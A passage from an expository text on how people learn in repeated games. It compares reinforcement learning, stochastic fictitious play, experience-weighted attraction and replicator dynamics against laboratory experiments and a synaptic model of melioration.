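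The second result fits poorly with exponential weights, because the informed players had exactly the information this rule uses and yet seemed to respond less to the past. It isn't decisive, since slow learners who choose each move about half the time also produce choices that look independent, and ten pairs are too few to reveal a weak dependence. The informed players may also have realised that their opponents could see their moves and tried harder to be unpredictable, deliberately randomising like Holmes and Moriarty.

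Mookherjee and Sopher later used games of pure conflict with four and six moves per player and varied the size of the payoffs. In *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games* (1997), they found large departures from equilibrium. In the model that best explained how play changed, players weight each move according to its average payoff so far.

### A simple rule against equilibrium

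Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, collected every experiment they could find with at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, and added a new experiment of their own. They tested versions of the Roth-Erev rule, in which only the move a player makes gains weight. They predicted each experiment by simulating it with parameters estimated from the others. Even a one-parameter version consistently predicted play better than equilibrium did.

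Equilibrium is a weak competitor, though, because it predicts no change over time. Erev and Roth also improved their predictions by adding forgetting and experimentation, or by using a version of fictitious play in which players usually choose the best reply to the opponent's past moves. The success of their simple rule is therefore good evidence that people adjust to experience, but not that they use only their own payoffs.

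The benefit of forgetting fits what people do when they choose repeatedly between two options with different chances of a reward. A Cross learner with a fixed step eventually settles permanently on one option. According to Sobel (2000, *Economists' Models of Learning*), people and mice tend instead to keep switching, choosing the better option more often than the worse one. Sobel suggests that they may have limited recall, misunderstand the task, or follow habits that work well in a changing world, where the worse option may later become the better one.

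People's learning also departs from the replicator equation, under which adding a constant to all payoffs changes nothing. In simple choice tasks, how fast people learn depends on whether the possible payoffs are gains or losses. An aspiration level could account for this.

### The payoffs of moves not made

*Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (Camerer and Ho, 1999) combines learning from received and foregone payoffs in a single model. Each move has a score, called its attraction. After every round, the move the player made gains its full payoff, and each other move gains δ times what it would have earned. (This δ is unrelated to the discount factor.) Old scores fade, and moves with higher scores become more likely. If δ = 0, the player learns only from the payoffs she receives, while if δ = 1, foregone payoffs count as much as received ones, as under exponential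 weights. Versions of fictitious play also have δ = 1, but average past payoffs instead of adding them up.

Camerer and Ho fitted the model to part of the data from three sets of experiments and used it to predict the rest. Their estimates of δ were generally around 0.5. The data usually rejected both extremes, although belief-based models did better in some games of pure conflict. In the 1997 working paper of the same title, they report that pure reinforcement models often fitted the first part of the data better than belief-based models but predicted the rest less well.

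A δ of one half is bad news for the replicator equation. Suppose that scores add up without fading. Since a player makes move i with probability xᵢ, the move's score grows on average by

[ δ + (1 − δ)xᵢ ] (Ay)ᵢ

per round. With δ = 1 this is the expected payoff, and the replicator equation follows as before. With δ = ½, a move that the player nearly always makes gets almost twice as much credit as a rare move with the same payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who almost always cooperate credit cooperation with about 3 per round and defection with only half of 5, or 2.5. If both start out cooperating at least 90 percent of the time, they will tend to keep cooperating, whereas replicator learners would drift to defection.

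But an estimate for a whole group may not describe anyone in it. If half the players had δ = 0 and the other half δ = 1, a model with a single δ for everyone could also produce an estimate near 0.5.

### Two rival models with nearly the same motion

Economists treated reinforcement learning and stochastic fictitious play as competing theories. In the first, a player repeats what has worked. In the second, she forms a belief about her opponent and then chooses a good reply, with some randomness. Hopkins (2002) proved in *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games* that the expected motion of both is a replicator equation with an added disturbance.

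The formulas from the earlier sections show why. In stochastic fictitious play, let the player's belief z be the average of the opponent's past moves, and let her make move i with probability proportional to e^(β(Az)ᵢ), where β measures how sharply she responds to expected payoffs. After t rounds, one more observation moves the belief about 1/t of the way towards the opponent's latest move. The belief therefore changes on average by (y − z)/t. By the same steps as for fading scores, her probabilities change on average by about

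(β/t) xᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay − (1/β)( ln xᵢ − Σ xₖ ln xₖ ) ].

This is the Sato-Crutchfield equation with forgetting strength 1/β and steps that shrink over time.

For the Roth-Erev rule with experimentation, suppose there are two moves and a small fraction ε of each payoff goes to the move the player did not make. With B balls in the urn, the probability x of move 1 changes on average by about

(1/B) [ x(1 − x)(π₁ − π₂) + ε( (1 − x)π₂ − xπ₁ ) ].

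The first term is the replicator equation. The second is the disturbance, which pulls x towards one half when the two payoffs are similar.

According to Hopkins, the main difference detectable in data is speed, because stochastic fictitious play learns faster. If payoffs average 4, the urn holds about 4t balls after t rounds, so the Roth-Erev learner's steps are proportional to 1/(4t). With β = 1, the belief learner's steps are proportional to 1/t, four times as large. Hopkins also shows that any mixed equilibrium that attracts nearby play under stochastic fictitious play attracts it under the disturbed form of reinforcement learning.

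Average play therefore does little to distinguish the two theories. Feltovich (2000), in *Reinforcement-based vs. Belief-based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric-information Games*, compared them in an experiment where some players had private information, and found that both predict cycling around the equilibrium. In market-entry games, where players decide whether to join a market that becomes less profitable as more people enter, Duffy and Hopkins show that both theories predict convergence to the same restricted set of Nash equilibria, but earlier experiments had not found play consistent with any Nash equilibrium.

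Better tests would change something that only one of the theories uses. For example, an experimenter could change the payoffs of the moves a player did not choose while keeping the received payoffs the same. Belief learners would respond to this change, but pure reinforcement learners would not. Having a computer opponent suddenly change its mixture would test how fast people adjust. To test the population-of-ideas reading, it is most important to examine each player's moves one round at a time.

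### One player at a time

In *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, Nyarko and Schotter (2000) point out that researchers usually propose learning models as accounts of individuals but then average over people or rounds when testing them. In their main experiment, 28 students played a game of pure conflict for 60 rounds, each against the same opponent throughout. Each chose Green or Red, and in the only equilibrium both players choose Red with probability 0.6. Before every round, the students wrote down how likely they thought their opponent was to play each color, and the experimenters paid them for accuracy.

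Nyarko and Schotter scored each model by the average squared difference between the probability it gave to Red and the actual choice, counted as 1 for Red and 0 for Green. A lower score is better, and always predicting one half scores 0.25. They also scored how well each model predicted changes from one round to the next.

| Model | Score for choices | Score for changes |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply, with some randomness, to stated beliefs | 0.126 | 0.255 |
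| Camerer and Ho's model | 0.198 | 0.477 |
| Fictitious play | 0.228 | 0.512 |
| Roth-Erev rule | 0.247 | 0.527 |

The Roth-Erev rule was hardly better than a coin toss at predicting an individual's next move. Its predictions changed little from round to round because the payoffs accumulated in the urn soon outweigh any new one. If a player earns about 4 points per round, a payoff of 5 can shift a probability of one half by at most about 0.06 after ten rounds and 0.01 after 50. Camerer and Ho's model also produced smooth paths, while the students' choices changed abruptly.

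If a model's prediction never changes, its score for changes equals the share of rounds in which the player switched, so the Roth-Erev scores roughly measure how often each student switched. The average was about half the time, but one student scored 0.92 and another 0.88. A player who draws each move independently from a steady mixture switches with probability 2x(1 − x), which is at most one half. Such a player would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of switching in over nine rounds out of ten. These two students cannot have been drawing an idea at random each round. They were alternating or reacting to their opponents' latest moves.

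Stated beliefs did far better, predicting both choices and changes more accurately than Camerer and Ho's model for 22 of the 28 students. For one student, they predicted every choice almost perfectly. This comparison favours beliefs, however, because the experimenters measured them just before each choice. A student who had already decided on Red may have reported a belief that justified it. The other models fitted about as well in a further group of 26 who stated no beliefs, so asking about beliefs probably did not change how people played. But that doesn't show that beliefs came before decisions. The stated-belief model also doesn't explain how experience produces beliefs, so it is an incomplete theory of learning.

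All the models predicted better when 28 other students faced a randomly chosen opponent each round. Nyarko and Schotter suspect that playing the same person repeatedly leads to "double and triple guessing". If so, the population-of-ideas reading is least accurate in the situation it describes, where the same two people keep playing each other.

### Cycles in groups and in pairs

The clearest laboratory cycles appear in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013). In 11 sessions, groups of eight people played versions of rock-paper-scissors for 25 periods of three minutes each. A player's payoff at any moment depended on the average mixture in the group. Players chose a mixture by clicking on a triangle whose colours showed what each mixture would currently earn. In some periods a player's mixture changed instantly, in others it moved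 gradually towards the point she had clicked, and in others everyone chose at once every nine seconds.

The games had the same equilibrium, in which players use rock and paper a quarter of the time each and scissors half the time. Compared with a tie, a win raised a player's payoff by more than a loss lowered it in the stable game, and by less in the unstable games, where theory predicts permanent cycles. When mixtures changed gradually, groups typically completed about ten cycles in three minutes. The cycles ran in the predicted direction, and they ran the other way in a game where the order of winning moves was reversed.

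Cycles also continued in the stable game, where theory predicts that they die out, but they were smaller. When everyone chose at once in that game, Cason and colleagues found no clear cycles, but a later reanalysis that corrected their counting method found significant ones.

The replicator equation correctly predicts the direction of the cycles but not their size. In the unstable games, it predicts cycles that grow until nearly everyone plays the same move at the same time. The observed cycles were smaller than even the Shapley triangle, the loop that exact best replies would produce. Cason and colleagues conclude that people were choosing best replies imprecisely. But the players could still have been replicator learners who forget, because near the rest point the Sato-Crutchfield equation, which describes such learners, differs from the equation for imprecise best replies only in speed.

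The experiment offers little evidence about learning within a mind. The coloured triangle let players follow the best colour without remembering anything. The cycles are also in the group's average, which may behave quite differently from any one player.

*Learning, Matching and Aggregation* (Hopkins, 1995) gives a simple example in which a crowd reaches a mixed equilibrium although nobody in it is mixing. Players earn 0.5 if they choose different moves and nothing if they choose the same one. Each chooses the move that would have earned more so far, after counting an initial preference for move 1. If two people start with the same preference of 0.25, they always choose the same move and never earn anything. In a large crowd with preferences spread evenly between 0 and 1, everyone starts with move 1. This adds 0.5 to the score of move 2, so those with a preference below 0.5 switch. Half the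 crowd now plays each move, which is the mixed equilibrium.

Experiments with fixed pairs address the question more directly. In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* (Engle-Warnick and Hopkins, 2006), each pair repeatedly played one of two games with three moves. Theory predicted that learning would reach the mixed equilibrium in one game and, if payoffs were high enough, move away from it in the other. Average play was close to equilibrium in both, but the data contained strong cycles. Two replicator learners would also cycle in a game of pure conflict. Fictitious play produces cycles too, so the result supports gradual adjustment to the other player more than any particular rule.

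### A possible mechanism in the brain

Brain research could provide more direct evidence of what happens inside one mind. Neuroscientists generally believe that learning depends partly on changes in synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration*, Loewenstein (2010) asks what choices would look like if synapses changed according to the covariance between reward and neural activity. Under this rule, a synapse becomes stronger when its activity tends to be above average in trials with high rewards.

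Suppose that an animal chooses option 1 with probability p. Let R₁ and R₂ be the average rewards of the two options, and let N₁ and N₂ be the average activity at a synapse when the animal chooses each one. If activity affects the reward only through the choice, the covariance is

p(1 − p)(N₁ − N₂)(R₁ − R₂).

The factors p(1 − p) and (R₁ − R₂) are the same as in the replicator equation for two moves. The change in each synapse alters the choice probability by an amount that depends on the network. Loewenstein shows that, for slow changes, the choice probability follows the replicator equation at some learning rate, whatever the network's structure. In a network where the first nerve cell to fire determines the choice, the rule is exactly Cross's rule. In the other networks he studied, the learning rate depends on p.

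This result was calculated for model networks with two options, not measured. It shows that a brain could produce replicator learning without anything resembling copies of ideas if its synapses follow a covariance rule.

Behavioural support for the theory is also less specific than it appears. Loewenstein's equation is one version of melioration, the psychological theory that people and animals shift towards whichever option currently gives more reward per choice. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* reports that many studies have confirmed melioration's predictions. But in the original version, the speed of the shift depends only on the difference in reward, with no factor p(1 − p), so someone who chose one option 95 percent of the time would shift as fast as someone who chose it half the time. Comparing people who start from different probabilities but face the same difference in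 reward would distinguish the two versions.
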